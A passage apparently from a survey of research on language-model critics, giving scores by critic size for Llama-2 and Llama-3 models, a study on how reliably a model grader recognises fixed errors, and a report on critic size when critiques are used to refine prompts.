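| Llama-2-7B | 70.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 73.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 72.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 82.2 |

Corrections were about as good with a Llama-2 critic of any size as with no critic. In the Llama-3 family, the larger critic scored 6.4 points higher than the smaller one. Yu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 critic to write critiques that led to preferred revisions, which raised its score to 81.1, nearly matching Llama-3-70B's.

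GPT-4's preferences are an imperfect measure of whether a revision fixed anything. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found 205 planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash fixed only when it received feedback. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the revisions made with and without feedback and preferred the corrected one only 54.6% of the time. Scores from a model grader may therefore not reflect the advantage of a critic that finds subtle errors.

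*Prompt Codebooks* (2026) reports a larger effect of critic size when critiques are used to improve the instructions in a prompt rather than to revise a single answer. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter Llama critic with a 3-billion-parameter one lowered overall accuracy on six benchmarks by 9.5 points. Critique quality may matter more in this use because a bad change to a prompt can affect every answer that follows.
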